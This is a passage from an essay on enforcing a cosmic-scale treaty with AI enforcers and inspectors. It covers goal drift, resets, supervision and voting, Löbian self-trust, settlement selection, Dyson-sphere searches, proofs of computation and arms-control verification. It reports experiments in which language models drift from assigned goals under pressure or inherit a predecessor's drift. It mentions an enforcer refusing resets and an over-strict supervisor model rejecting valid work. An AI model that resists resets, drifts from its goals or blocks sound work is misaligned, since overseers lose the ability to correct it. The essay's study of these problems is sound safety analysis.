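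Kowald accepts that such a probe is possible, but doubts that anyone would want to build it. Greater accuracy slows reproduction, and builders who live for at most a few thousand years would have little interest in distant stars. Parties to an agreement meant to last billions of years would have a much stronger motive to build one. But if they were racing for territory, they might be tempted to save time by checking for errors less.

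*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) observes that probes will keep spreading as long as they reproduce faster than they fail. This answers Kowald's puzzle about alien probes, but the parties to an agreement need more than continued spread. A probe that breaks down loses them some territory, but one that keeps reproducing after an error disables its nightwatchman is as dangerous as one that escaped without a nightwatchman.

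Sagan and Newman suggested in 1983 that civilisations might avoid building self-replicating probes for fear of dangerous mutations. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) concludes that this fear would not deter every civilisation, partly because designers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead. But it also criticises an earlier, reassuring argument based on comparing the number of probe replications with the number of cell divisions in a human body. A single probe would probably have many parts that each correspond to a cell, so there would be more chances for error than the comparison implies.

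The parties could make most such errors harmless by designing the factory to stop unless the enforcer's fingerprint matches. Ellery also suggests limiting the number of generations, which would end a rogue line of probes unless the same error had disabled the counter.

With precautions like these, Earl and Andy could reasonably expect the text of their agreement and the enforcer they tested to survive unchanged in storage. But a settlement could keep a perfect copy of the agreement and still ignore it. And if learning changed an enforcer's aims, error correction would preserve the new aims as faithfully as it had the original ones.

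## Keeping an enforcer's goals stable while it learns

An enforcer in Andromeda has to keep learning which factories could build a probe, how the local machines work and what new kinds of mind people have created. Even if its memory stays perfectly accurate, what it learns could change its goals.

### Whether goals are separate from knowledge

An AI might keep its goals in a separate file, for example as a utility function that scores possible outcomes. Learning would improve its predictions without changing the file. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that, in a simple mathematical model, such an agent will not choose to alter its utility function. The agent judges every change by its current goals. If it wants Andy to keep his promises, it will expect him to keep fewer of them once it stops wanting that, so it has no reason to make the change.

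With this design, Earl and Andy could preserve the enforcer's goals by storing enough copies of the file, but they would still have to deal with ontological change. The proof also assumes that the agent acts on the file. In practice, some learned part of the system would have to decide whether a given computation counts as torture, and that part could drift while the file stayed the same.

Humans seem to have no such separate record of their values, and their goals change with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments. Forethought suggests that such changes probably helped our ancestors to reproduce, so designers who understood how an AI forms its goals might be able to build one without most of them, though it would still have to learn. Today's language models also have no separate record of their goals, since training adjusts the same billions of weights for everything they do.

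Earl and Andy should therefore prefer an enforcer with separate goals, even if it is somewhat less capable. Nobody has yet shown how to build a generally intelligent system with separate goals, so they also need a plan for an enforcer whose goals might drift.

### Five ways to limit drift, and what they cost

Forethought's lock-in paper proposes giving the most power to systems that have changed the least. The most direct way to do this is to regularly reset an AI to a state people have already tested. Suppose an enforcer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of drifting in each year of experience. If it runs for 1,000 years without a reset, it has about a 63% chance of drifting. If it is reset every year, the chance that it has drifted at any given moment is at most about one in a thousand.

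A reset erases useful knowledge along with any drift. If a fresh copy needs a month of briefing, yearly resets take up a twelfth of its time, and monthly resets leave no time for work. Resets also don't help if the cause of drift remains. If an argument in the settlement's library corrupted the last copy, it may corrupt the next one too. A drifted enforcer might also refuse to be reset, so something outside its control, such as a timer in a simple, verified program, has to carry out the reset.

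For work that needs years of accumulated knowledge, the paper suggests supervision by copies that have learned less. A researcher might study a new weapon for a decade while other copies, which spend far less time on the subject, approve or reject each design. The supervisors won't be able to judge every step, but they may be able to stop anything catastrophic. They will also reject some good ideas because they don't understand them. If they study the subject long enough to understand it, they risk drifting the same way as the researcher.

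Tools that read an AI's internal activity could ease this problem by letting a supervisor watch for a change in the researcher's goals without reading the argument that caused it. These tools would have to be much better than those auditors use on current models.

The institution can also keep testing its systems after they enter service. Before spreading an important new theory, it could teach the theory to a few copies and check that their goals had not changed. This delays the use of new knowledge and takes computing power, but the institution could run quick tests first and thorough ones only if something looked suspicious. The testers' own goals might also drift if they see the same information. The paper's remedy is to let even a few worried testers raise an alarm, after which the institution resets both the testers and the system they were testing.

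Voting deals with drift that is effectively random. Several copies with slightly different histories judge a case separately, and the majority decides. If each of three voters has an independent 1% chance of having drifted, the chance of a wrong majority is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%.

This calculation fails if one argument can persuade all of them. Suppose there is a 0.2% chance that they meet such an argument.

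| Voters | Wrong majority from independent drift | Wrong majority including the shared argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.23% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.201% |

Adding voters never lowers the risk below 0.2%. If a new argument of this kind had a 0.2% chance of appearing each century, the chance of avoiding all of them for 100,000 years would be about 14%. Using voters with different designs would help only if the same argument did not persuade them all. Voting also multiplies the computing power needed for each decision.

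The institution could shield its working systems from dangerous arguments, just as it could shield its stored judges. The paper suggests building weak AIs that recognise dangerous lines of thought and keep the stronger systems away from them. An extreme institution could also stop technological and social change, so that it never met a case its founders had not considered. But if it froze its technology too early, it might be unable to leave Earth before the Sun made the planet uninhabitable.

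An enforcer needs to do some philosophy if it has to decide which new minds the torture ban protects, but it doesn't need to settle whether Earl or Andy has the better values. If it came to believe that only hedonium was worth having, it might stop protecting Earl's copies, even if its reasoning was sound. Forethought says that all institutions that pursue philosophy far enough might converge on similar behaviour, for example if there are moral truths to discover. In that case, an enforcer could keep upholding a bargain between different values only by leaving some philosophical questions unexamined.

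According to the lock-in paper, it is more likely than not that an institution with all these options could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to. This judgment is about systems that nobody has built, and it depends on the institution having no serious rivals, because resets, supervision and voting all slow the institution down. A nightwatchman that allows no independent superintelligence in its settlement could tolerate the delay, but an enforcer that has to compete with Andy's own AIs might not be able to.

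### What experiments on present AI systems have found

Researchers can already measure a simple kind of goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, made four language models act as portfolio managers in a simulated stock market and gave each a goal, such as keeping its portfolio's carbon emissions low. Low emissions and high profits required different stocks, so the researchers could use a model's purchases to measure its drift. If a model put 80% of its budget into stocks that fit its goal in an undisturbed run and 60% in a test, its drift score was 0.2.

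In one test, the models managed their portfolios for 30 simulated quarters while reading news of successful rivals and emails from unhappy investors, none of which directly told them to change their goal. When the instructions simply stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for models told to minimise emissions. Telling the models that this was their only goal reduced drift significantly in every case.

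In a harder test, the models had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. The profit phase lasted up to 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens (word fragments). GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never drifted in 240 runs, though in the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell stocks that no longer fitted its goal. Models generally drifted more by keeping the wrong stocks than by buying them. If enforcers have the same tendency, an early sign of drift might be failing to punish a breach.

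Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the profit phase with one long message of repeated text, the models drifted much less, so distance from the original instructions alone did not explain it. When they replaced the models' own earlier replies with random text, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that models tend to continue the patterns of behavior in their records. Most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

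Newer models resist the same pressure better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 30-quarter test on models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All the models except GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, stayed on their goal with only minor fluctuations. Each model then took over a portfolio from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted, and received a record of everything GPT-4o mini had done. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal, and in a longer test that also involved switching goals, only GPT-5.1 did. Many of the others understood the goal and invested new money correctly, but kept the unsuitable stocks they had inherited.

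In another of these experiments, the researchers replaced a model's instructions after 15 quarters but left its record in place. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. The version of Claude that reasons at length before acting usually switched to the new one.

These findings suggest that resetting an enforcer to its original goals may not be enough if the fresh copy then reads years of its predecessor's decisions. It would be safer to brief the copy on the facts and withhold the predecessor's conduct and reasoning, at least until the copy has reached its own view. But the copy would then have to rediscover much of what its predecessor had learned.

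Pressure on a model can also be more effective when it appeals to good values. Arike and colleagues found that messages worked best when they presented the other goal as helpful, harmless or honest. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) similarly reports that AI coding agents broke their instructions increasingly often when the pressure appealed to a safety-related value such as security or privacy. The models differed, however, and Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy. Andy might therefore do better to argue that Earl's copies were unhappy and that replacing them with hedonium would be merciful than to ask an enforcer openly to favour him.

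A supervisor's goals can drift too. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes systems in which several AIs divide up a task and one of them checks the results. A common fault is that the checker rejects work that already meets the goal, because it overemphasizes its role of admitting only answers beyond doubt. A supervisor with this fault could stop an enforcer from acting, even while letting nothing dangerous through.

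These experiments are weak evidence about a purpose-built enforcer. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and they received their goals as written instructions, whereas an enforcer's designers would presumably build its goals in more deeply. The models' weights stayed fixed, so the experiments tested how models respond to what they read, not how further training would change them. A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel, but an enforcer would have to run for billions of years. The improvement between 2025 and 2026 is encouraging, but the inherited drift shows that a system can pass one stability test and fail another that differs only in what the system has read.

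### Trusting a more capable successor

An enforcer may at some point need to build a better version of itself, for instance because a settlement has invented weapons the enforcer does not understand. The enforcer would have full control over its successor's design, but it could not predict everything the successor would do, because the successor would be more intelligent. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the basic version of this difficulty the tiling agents problem, in which an agent tries to make sure that its future selves will serve its present goals. The paper also points out that an agent's future self is another part of its environment. Ordinary learning therefore raises the same difficulty as building a new machine.

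Suppose an enforcer acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and wants to build a successor with the same rule. Since it cannot check the successor's future actions one by one, it needs a general guarantee that anything the successor proves safe really is safe. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb prevents this. Let T be a consistent set of rules for proving things, strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Löb's theorem states that if T can prove

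"if T proves P, then P is true",

then T can already prove P. An enforcer that could prove this guarantee for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including "this experiment is safe" when the experiment would destroy the galaxy. So if its reasoning is consistent, it cannot prove that its own reasoning is always right, and it cannot prove this about a successor that reasons by the same rules.

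The enforcer could still approve a successor that used weaker rules. But that successor could approve only a still weaker one, so each generation could prove less than the one before. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem, called the Löbian obstacle, in 2013, along with two ways to construct an endless series of agents that never fall below a chosen level of reasoning. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) calls these constructions clever but nonstandard. It suggests that letting a machine rewrite only some parts of its own code would be more practical.

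The obstacle affects logics of knowledge and belief as well as proofs about computer code. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several of the standard logics become inconsistent when an agent uses them to reason about itself, and offers two alternatives that avoid this.

Other researchers have stopped requiring proof. An agent that assigns probabilities can be almost sure of its successor's judgment without claiming it is infallible, and Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to such agents. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch results in which, under certain conditions, an agent that maximises expected utility never strictly prefers to modify itself. Their agents follow versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a policy for every situation in advance instead of deciding after each observation.

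*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* points out that one of these conditions is logical omniscience, meaning that the agent knows every consequence of its beliefs. No real computer could meet this condition. The paper, which is online and unreviewed, tries to replace it with a requirement that the agent's errors shrink as it learns, so that the average gain it sees in modifying itself tends to zero. Even if the proof is right, the agent could still make mistakes along the way, because only the average has to tend to zero. An enforcer that wrongly rewrote its goals once, early on, might never correct the error.

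Checking changes case by case also has limits. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) argues that no test, however good, can fully verify self-modifications, because programs can refer to themselves. The usual way to show such a limit is to imagine a program that looks up what the checker will conclude about it and then does the opposite. The paper finds that a system can avoid the problem by restricting itself to a finite set of possible changes and a bounded evaluation of each.

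*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes an AI system with restrictions of this kind. The system can change only a small add-on and the software around a frozen base model. Each change must pass a statistical check, and the checks share a fixed error budget. An enforcer could stay within such a budget by making each check stricter than the last. If the k-th change may go wrong with probability at most 0.6% divided by k², the total risk over an unlimited number of changes stays just under 1%. But the thousandth change would then need a failure risk of no more than six in a billion, which would take an enormous number of tests to establish. The method can also only select among behaviours that the frozen model already produces, so it could not give an enforcer fundamentally new abilities.

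Earl and Andy could avoid much of the difficulty by delaying departure until technology is close to its limits, as Forethought's nightwatchman proposal recommends. The enforcer would then have little need for a more capable successor. If they leave earlier, a frozen enforcer would have to hold back the settlement's technology to avoid being overtaken. An enforcer that improved itself would have to trust its successors, and nobody has yet worked out what would justify that trust.

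### Selection among settlements

The overall mix of goals can change even if no individual system drifts. Suppose half of all settlements establish 1% more settlements per generation than the others, and pass this tendency on. After 1,000 generations, descendants of the faster group would make up 99.995% of all settlements. This selection also magnifies rare faults. If one enforcer in a billion drifted towards approving launches more readily, and its settlements gained the same 1% advantage, their descendants would be as numerous as the rest after about 2,100 generations.

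The race for unclaimed stars in Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* results from such selection. It requires a lack of enforceable property rights, colonists whose values vary or can change, colonies that are free to act on those values, and enough time for selection to work. In the model, an average of only one seed from each colony at the very front survives to found another colony, so these colonies have little to spare for anything except expansion. In a later essay, Hanson (2008) adds that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

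Carl Shulman, who co-wrote Forethought's lock-in paper, argued in 2012 that peaceful settlers could keep up with rivals that care only about expansion. A civilisation that wants to fill the universe with happy lives, for example, could expand as fast as possible and start creating those lives only once there is nothing left to claim. Its probes would have to carry its goals, but these take up very little memory compared with the knowledge any probe needs. If the extra data slowed a probe by one part in a trillion, the probe would fall behind by only a hundredth of a light-year over 10 billion light-years. Cosmic expansion limits how far anyone can travel, so the gap never grows large enough to matter. Digital copying would also prevent most of the mutations that drive evolution in living things.

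The effect of a small advantage in speed depends on the number of generations of probes. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg proposed launching probes from a single solar system directly to every reachable galaxy, where each would build more probes and send them to every star. This scheme, summarised in the EA Forum post *Relativistic Colonization*, needs only about two generations, over which a 1% advantage would raise the faster group's share from 50% to about 50.5%. But *Space races* cautions that the scheme is not optimised for speed.

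Long journeys also make an enforcer's delays less important. Suppose probes take no time to build and travel at half the speed of light, but a nightwatchman takes a year to inspect each one before launch. Probes that hop 5 light-years at a time would need 11 years per hop instead of 10, and would soon fall behind rivals without a nightwatchman. A probe crossing two million light-years in one journey would lose one year in four million.

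Shulman's argument is more convincing if the parties launch directly to distant galaxies, and Hanson's is more convincing if settlers spread by short hops without common rules. A value-sharing agreement could make the first scenario more likely by assigning territory before departure and limiting the number of generations. Hanson doubted that anyone could enforce property rights against probes travelling near the speed of light. A nightwatchman would not have to chase them, because it would inspect each probe before launch and travel on board. This protection would weaken if an enforcer stopped checking launches properly, because its descendants would spread fastest.

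### Whether resets would harm the enforcer

An AI enforcer intelligent enough to apply a treaty might have experiences and interests of its own, as a stored judge might. If so, an institution that relied on frequent resets and some kinds of testing might be a moral catastrophe. Forethought's lock-in paper leaves the question open, but suggests that what harms an AI could differ greatly from what harms a person, and that designers might be able to build minds that resets don't harm.

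Earl and Andy might disagree about whether a reset harms the enforcer. If only pleasure and pain matter, as Andy may believe, a painless reset does no harm as long as the fresh copy is equally happy. But if losing all one's memories and plans is a kind of death, yearly resets of the 2 × 10^21 nightwatchmen in the earlier example would mean that many deaths a year. Tests could be worse than resets, because testers might put copies through simulated disasters to see how they behave under stress.

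The parties could store the enforcer's old states instead of erasing them, so that they could be restarted later. This would preserve the enforcer's memories but would also create an archive of minds that may have drifted, any of which could be dangerous if stolen or restarted carelessly. Alternatively, the parties could design an enforcer that does not mind being reset, which would also make it less likely to resist. But its consent would prove little, since its designers would have chosen what it wanted.

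The agreement might forbid the methods that keep its enforcer loyal. If a ban on torture protects every being that can suffer, it would also cover an enforcer that suffers during its tests, and that enforcer would be expected to apply the ban. Earl and Andy would therefore need to decide before launch whether the enforcer counts as a protected mind. If they cannot tell, they have a moral reason to prefer an enforcer with separate goals, which would need fewer resets and tests.

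## Monitoring compliance from a distance

Earl can monitor Andromeda through telescopes or rely on reports from a machine already there. Telescopes can detect large-scale industry but cannot show what a computer is computing, so Earl cannot use them to check whether Andy is running the promised copies of Earl.

### What waste heat reveals

A civilisation must give off as much energy as it uses, or it would keep getting hotter. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014) argues that most of this energy would leave as mid-infrared radiation. Machines at about room temperature glow most strongly at wavelengths near 10 micrometres, whereas stars like the Sun shine mostly in visible and near-infrared light. A swarm of solar collectors around a star, known as a Dyson sphere, would therefore dim the star's visible light and add an infrared glow.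 Very large collectors might also make the star flicker as they passed in front of it.

Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, looked for this pattern in 129 nearby galaxies. Their model removes a fraction of the starlight and re-emits that energy as heat. They fitted it to each galaxy's brightness at 24 wavelengths, while allowing for ordinary stars, dust and a bright central black hole. They then tested the method by adding artificial signals to the data, and found that in galaxies that form few new stars, they could detect swarms that used 4–5% of the starlight.

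The model fitted none of the real galaxies better with a swarm than without one. Curtis and colleagues conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies contain swarms using a quarter of their starlight. Sensitivity has improved quickly since *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (2015), which could rule out only galaxies that turned more than 85% of their starlight into waste heat.

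A trespasser could still hide a great deal. In a galaxy of a hundred billion average stars, 4% of the starlight is the output of four billion stars. Hiding would be easier in dusty galaxies, because dust also absorbs starlight and glows in the infrared. A trespasser could also run its machines colder, since the new limits apply only to swarms warmer than about 100 kelvin (−173 °C). But a machine at 30 kelvin needs 10,000 times as much surface area as one at 300 kelvin to radiate the same heat.

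Better telescopes would not shorten the delay much. Suppose settlers land at the centre of an uninhabited galaxy, a flat disc 100,000 light-years across. They spread at a tenth of the speed of light and use all the starlight they reach. After 100,000 years they have covered 4% of the disc, which is about enough for present methods to detect. If the galaxy is as far away as Andromeda, Earl sees this 2.6 million years after the landing, when the settlers have held the whole galaxy for 2.1 million years. A telescope a hundred times more sensitive would bring the discovery forward by only 90,000 years.

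The heat Andromeda gives off limits how much Andy can be computing, but Earl cannot tell from it whose mind a computer is running. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, so at room temperature each watt allows at most about 3.5 × 10^20 erasures a second. If Andromeda gave off less heat than the promised copies required, Earl would know that Andy was cheating, unless Andy had computers that avoid erasing bits.

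### How a careful search produced false candidates

Project Hephaistos, a search for Dyson spheres led from Uppsala University, shows how easily an observer could accuse an innocent settlement. Like a treaty monitor, it has to find rare objects among a very large number of ordinary ones. Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) started with about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light-years and removed those with a more ordinary explanation than a Dyson sphere.

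| Stage | Stars left |
|---|---|
| Stars in all three catalogues used | about 5 million |
| Detected at two mid-infrared wavelengths | about 320,000 |
| Brightness fits a star with a partial Dyson sphere | 11,243 |
| Not in a dusty nebula, according to a neural network | 5,732 |
| No sign of youth, variability or other known problems | 5,137 |
| Infrared signal clearly above the noise | 368 |
| Passed inspection by eye | 7 |

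At the last stage, 328 of the 368 stars turned out to be blends, in which the infrared light came partly from another object nearby. The seven stars that passed, labelled A to G, were all small and red, with no obvious contamination.

Within weeks, *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and Siemion, 2024) reported radio sources close to A, B and G, and suggested that dust-covered galaxies far behind the stars were producing the infrared light. Later radio images confirmed this for G. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) compared the exact positions of the stars and the infrared sources. It found strong evidence of contamination for B and C and weaker evidence for A, E and F, but D still appeared uncontaminated.

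In *Project Hephaistos*, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) then observed D and E with the James Webb Space Telescope. Each star had a galaxy about one arcsecond away in the sky, which accounted for the extra infrared light. The older infrared telescope could not separate objects less than about six arcseconds apart. Earlier checks had included sharper images, but they missed the galaxy behind D because those images were in visible and near-infrared light, where dusty galaxies of this kind are faint.

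In the original search, Suazo's team also underestimated how often such coincidences would happen. A given star has about a 1.2 in 100,000 chance of lying within 3.25 arcseconds of a suitably bright background galaxy. The team applied this rate to the roughly 200,000 stars with infrared detections, which gives about two coincidences. But Zackrisson and colleagues point out that some of those stars may have been detectable in the infrared only because a galaxy was behind them. Applying the rate to all five million stars gives about 60. That is too high, since other filters would have removed many of them, but it shows how much the estimate depends on whether stars are counted before or after selecting for infrared detections. A treaty monitor would make the same mistake if it calculated its error rate only from settlements that already looked suspicious.

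Single stars also become much harder to monitor as distance grows. *Project Hephaistos I* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2022) found that at most 2 in 100,000 stars within about 330 light-years could have a room-temperature sphere capturing 90% of their light. Within 16,000 light-years, the upper limit was about 80 in 100,000.

### An inspector inside the settlement

To check Andy's computers, Earl needs an embedded inspector, a monitor that is placed inside another party's settlement and reports on it or acts there. A nightwatchman could do this job, but an inspector that only has to observe can be much weaker.

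The inspector has to know how many computers Andy has and where they get their power. Otherwise Andy could show it the same machines twice, or run the promised copies only in the buildings it visits. The inspector also has to see which programs the machines run and what information goes into them, because a faithful copy of Earl could be miserable in a badly made simulated world. An inspector that travels on the first probe can count every machine from the beginning, so it does not have to trust Andy's inventory.

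A monitor would not need to examine every machine. If Andy secretly switched 1% of his machines to hedonium, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of those about 95% of the time, however many machines he had. This works only if Andy cannot predict which machines will be sampled or change their programs before the check.

Telescopes could help check the inspector's figures. If the inspector has accounted for machines that give off 100 units of heat, but observers elsewhere measure 130, something is missing from the inventory. With present methods, astronomers could detect a gap only if it equalled at least several per cent of a galaxy's starlight, but observers in neighbouring star systems could detect smaller gaps.

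Earl must also know that a report really came from the inspector. Ordinary digital signatures rely on mathematical problems that somebody might solve over millions of years. Mark Wegman and Larry Carter published a method in 1981 that avoids this risk by using secret random numbers, or keys, that sender and receiver share in advance. If each report uses a new 256-bit key, a forger without the key would have less than one chance in 10^30 of success per attempt, even with unlimited computing power and a report of over a million words. Keys for a yearly report over a billion years would take up only 32 gigabytes.

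The inspector should erase each key after using it, so that anyone who later captured the inspector could not forge earlier reports. But Earl holds the same keys and could forge reports himself, so other parties would have no reason to accept the inspector's reports as evidence against Andy. The inspector could therefore add an ordinary signature that anyone can check. Neither method shows that a report is true. If Andy controlled everything the inspector's sensors received, it would report whatever he chose to show it. If he captured the inspector and its remaining keys, he could forge later reports.

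### What silence means

An inspector that Andy has cut off cannot send an accusation, but Earl can still learn something if it was supposed to report on a fixed schedule. How much he learns depends on how reliable the transmitter is. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance in a given century that Andy attacks the inspector and silences it, and a 1% chance that its only transmitter breaks down. If the reports stop, the chance that Andy is responsible is

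0.001/(0.001 + 0.01), or about 9%.

With three transmitters that fail independently, the chance that all three break down is one in a million. If all three went silent, the probability of an attack would be 99.9%. Spare transmitters are useful even if the first never fails, because they make it harder for Andy to blame silence on a breakdown.

Earl and Andy should agree in advance on what happens if a report goes missing. Earl might keep running hedonium but set the output aside until a second inspector reports. If he stopped at once, a broken transmitter could end the trade for five million years, but if he did nothing, silencing the inspector would become the easiest way to cheat.

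### Whether the inspector should act

An inspector that reports only to Earl does not shorten the response lag. The parties could instead have it report to others in Andromeda, or give it some power of its own.

| What the inspector can do | Time before Andy faces consequences | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Earl | About five million years | Losing the trade may not be enough to deter Andy |
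| Report to other settlements in Andromeda | Years to a few hundred thousand years | They may not care about Earl |
| Take control of the machines promised to Earl | Days to years | Andy may be able to take them back |
| Use force anywhere in the settlement | Days to years | Whoever captures the inspector can rule the settlement |

Reporting to Andy's neighbours would help most if they also depended on the inspector. If the inspector certified their trades with Andy, they would have a reason to respond when it withdrew his certificate.

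Giving the inspector control over the promised machines seems the best choice for the trade between Earl and Andy. The inspector could correct a breach itself without having any power over the rest of the settlement, and Andy could not cheat without openly attacking the inspector. Clauses against dangers such as vacuum decay need an enforcer that can use force, because the inspector would not control the machines involved and its report would arrive after the disaster.

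An inspector with the power to act must decide without hearing from anyone in another galaxy. A mistaken seizure does damage at once, whereas there are millions of years to correct a mistaken report. As with paired enforcers, the parties could let one inspector freeze a suspicious machine but require two to agree before confiscating it.

### Proving that a computation was run

Andy might also be able to convince Earl with a cryptographic proof of computation, a short piece of data showing that a particular program, given a particular input, produced a particular output. Checking the proof takes far less work than running the program.

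To make such a proof, Andy's computer first records the program's run as a table, with one row for the machine's state at each step. The program's rules determine how each row follows from the one before. The computer then converts the table into polynomials, expressions such as 3x² + 2x + 1, so that any wrong row breaks an equation between them. Two different polynomials of degree d can be equal at no more than d points. If Earl checks the equation at one point chosen at random from N possibilities, his chance of missing an error is therefore at most d/N. If d is a trillion and N is 2^128, that limit is about 3 in 10^27.

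Andy's computer can generate the random point itself, so Earl does not have to choose it through a five-million-year exchange of messages. The computer fixes the table by publishing its fingerprint, then uses the fingerprint to generate the point. It cannot then alter the table without also changing the point. Silvio Micali described non-interactive proofs of this kind in 1994. They are only as secure as the hash function that makes the fingerprint.

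Today, proving that a program ran usually takes thousands of times as much computing as running it, and sometimes much more. Andy could reduce the computing needed by dividing the run into segments and proving a random sample. If proving a segment took a thousand times as much computing as running it, proving one segment in 100,000 would add only 1% to the total. If he had faked 1% of the segments and the sample contained 10,000 segments, his chance of escaping detection would be about 2 in 10^44.

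A valid proof would still leave several ways to cheat. Andy could run a copy of Earl once and send the same proof again later, so each run should include fresh information, such as part of Earl's latest message. The proof also wouldn't cover other machines, so it could show that Andy runs the copies he promised, but not that he never tortures anyone.

A harder problem is that proving Andy ran the program doesn't prove that anyone had the promised experiences. If consciousness depends only on the program, a proof that Andy ran an accurate copy of Earl is good evidence that somebody like Earl had those experiences. But some theories hold that consciousness depends on the machine's physical structure, in which case a conventional computer could run the program perfectly without anyone experiencing anything.

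The parties could also disagree about how to count identical copies. Suppose Andy promises a million identical copies of Earl living through the same day. He might run the program once and argue that a million identical runs would contain no more experience than one. A proof can show how many times he ran the program, provided each run has its own input, but not whether the repetition matters. Earl and Andy therefore have to agree before departure on which program, input and hardware will count as keeping the promise. Even then, the proof can only confirm that Andy met their definition, which may not capture what Earl wanted.

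### What inspections have achieved on Earth

Arms control also combines remote observation with inspectors on the ground. Countries can count missile silos and bombers in satellite images, but not the warheads inside a missile. *After New START* (2026) explains that New START limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in total. Inspections let each side check the other's declarations.

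Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses* reports that New START provided for 18 on-site inspections a year and two data exchanges. The United States and Russia carried out more than 300 inspections and exchanged over 25,000 notifications in ten years, according to buzb.uz's *New START expires*.

The inspections ended well before the treaty did. The two countries agreed to stop them in 2020 because of COVID-19, and extended the treaty for five years in 2021. Russia rejected American efforts to restart inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that Putin cited American support for Ukraine, a reason unrelated to warhead numbers.

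New START's limits seem to have lasted longer than its inspections, but compliance became harder to confirm. Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. In September 2025, Russia offered to keep to the main limits for another year without verification. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement. Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) states that there were then no active negotiations on new limits, although Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* mentions reports that the United States and Russia had agreed to keep talking.

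New START gave the United States and Russia the right to inspect each other's nuclear forces, but inspectors still needed the host to let them in. An inspector that lived in Andromeda from the beginning wouldn't have this problem, but if Andy became stronger than the inspector, he could suspend its work as easily as Russia suspended the New START inspections. The United States could respond to Russia within days, while a response from the Milky Way would take millions of years to reach Andy.

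Proposals for AI treaties come closer to Earl's problem because they also have to verify what computers are doing. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that computing hardware is easier to monitor than data or algorithms because large AI projects need large facilities. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty led by the United States and China that relies on monitoring this hardware. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22.

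To enforce these limits, the treaty would ban anyone from keeping more computing power outside monitored sites than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, power use, informers and short-notice inspections. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant monitors to build into them. Scher and colleagues think this would work technically if governments adopted it now, but they see no political will for it yet and expect advances in AI to make it less effective.

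Plan A, the route to a delayed superintelligence in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, would similarly have each country move its chips to data centres that the other could audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the project's estimate that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips. The project calculates that a country using the missing 1.5% for a secret military AI would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. No one has tested this estimate against a real attempt at concealment.

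Ten years might be long enough for Plan A, which aims to finish its work within a decade or two, but it is far too short for an agreement meant to last billions of years. If the visible 98.5% of an industry stayed the same size while the hidden 1.5% kept doubling, the hidden part would catch up after about six doublings. The parties to a permanent agreement therefore have to keep looking for hidden industry rather than rely on one good inventory.

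Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that this kind of monitoring is never "trustless", despite its supporters' claims, because the parties still have to trust the first declarations, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and the rules for judging evidence. Friedman also objects that monitoring gives neither side a reason to stay in the agreement as their relative power changes. Putting the inspector on the first probe would remove the need for a declaration from Andy, but the other objections apply in Andromeda too.

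### When most alarms are false

When breaches are rare, most of the settlements flagged by even a very accurate monitor can be innocent. Suppose an agreement covers a million settlements, and one of them commits a breach each year. If the monitor catches every breach but also flags one honest settlement in 10,000 each year, it produces about 100 false alarms for each true one, so a flagged settlement has only about a 1% chance of being guilty.

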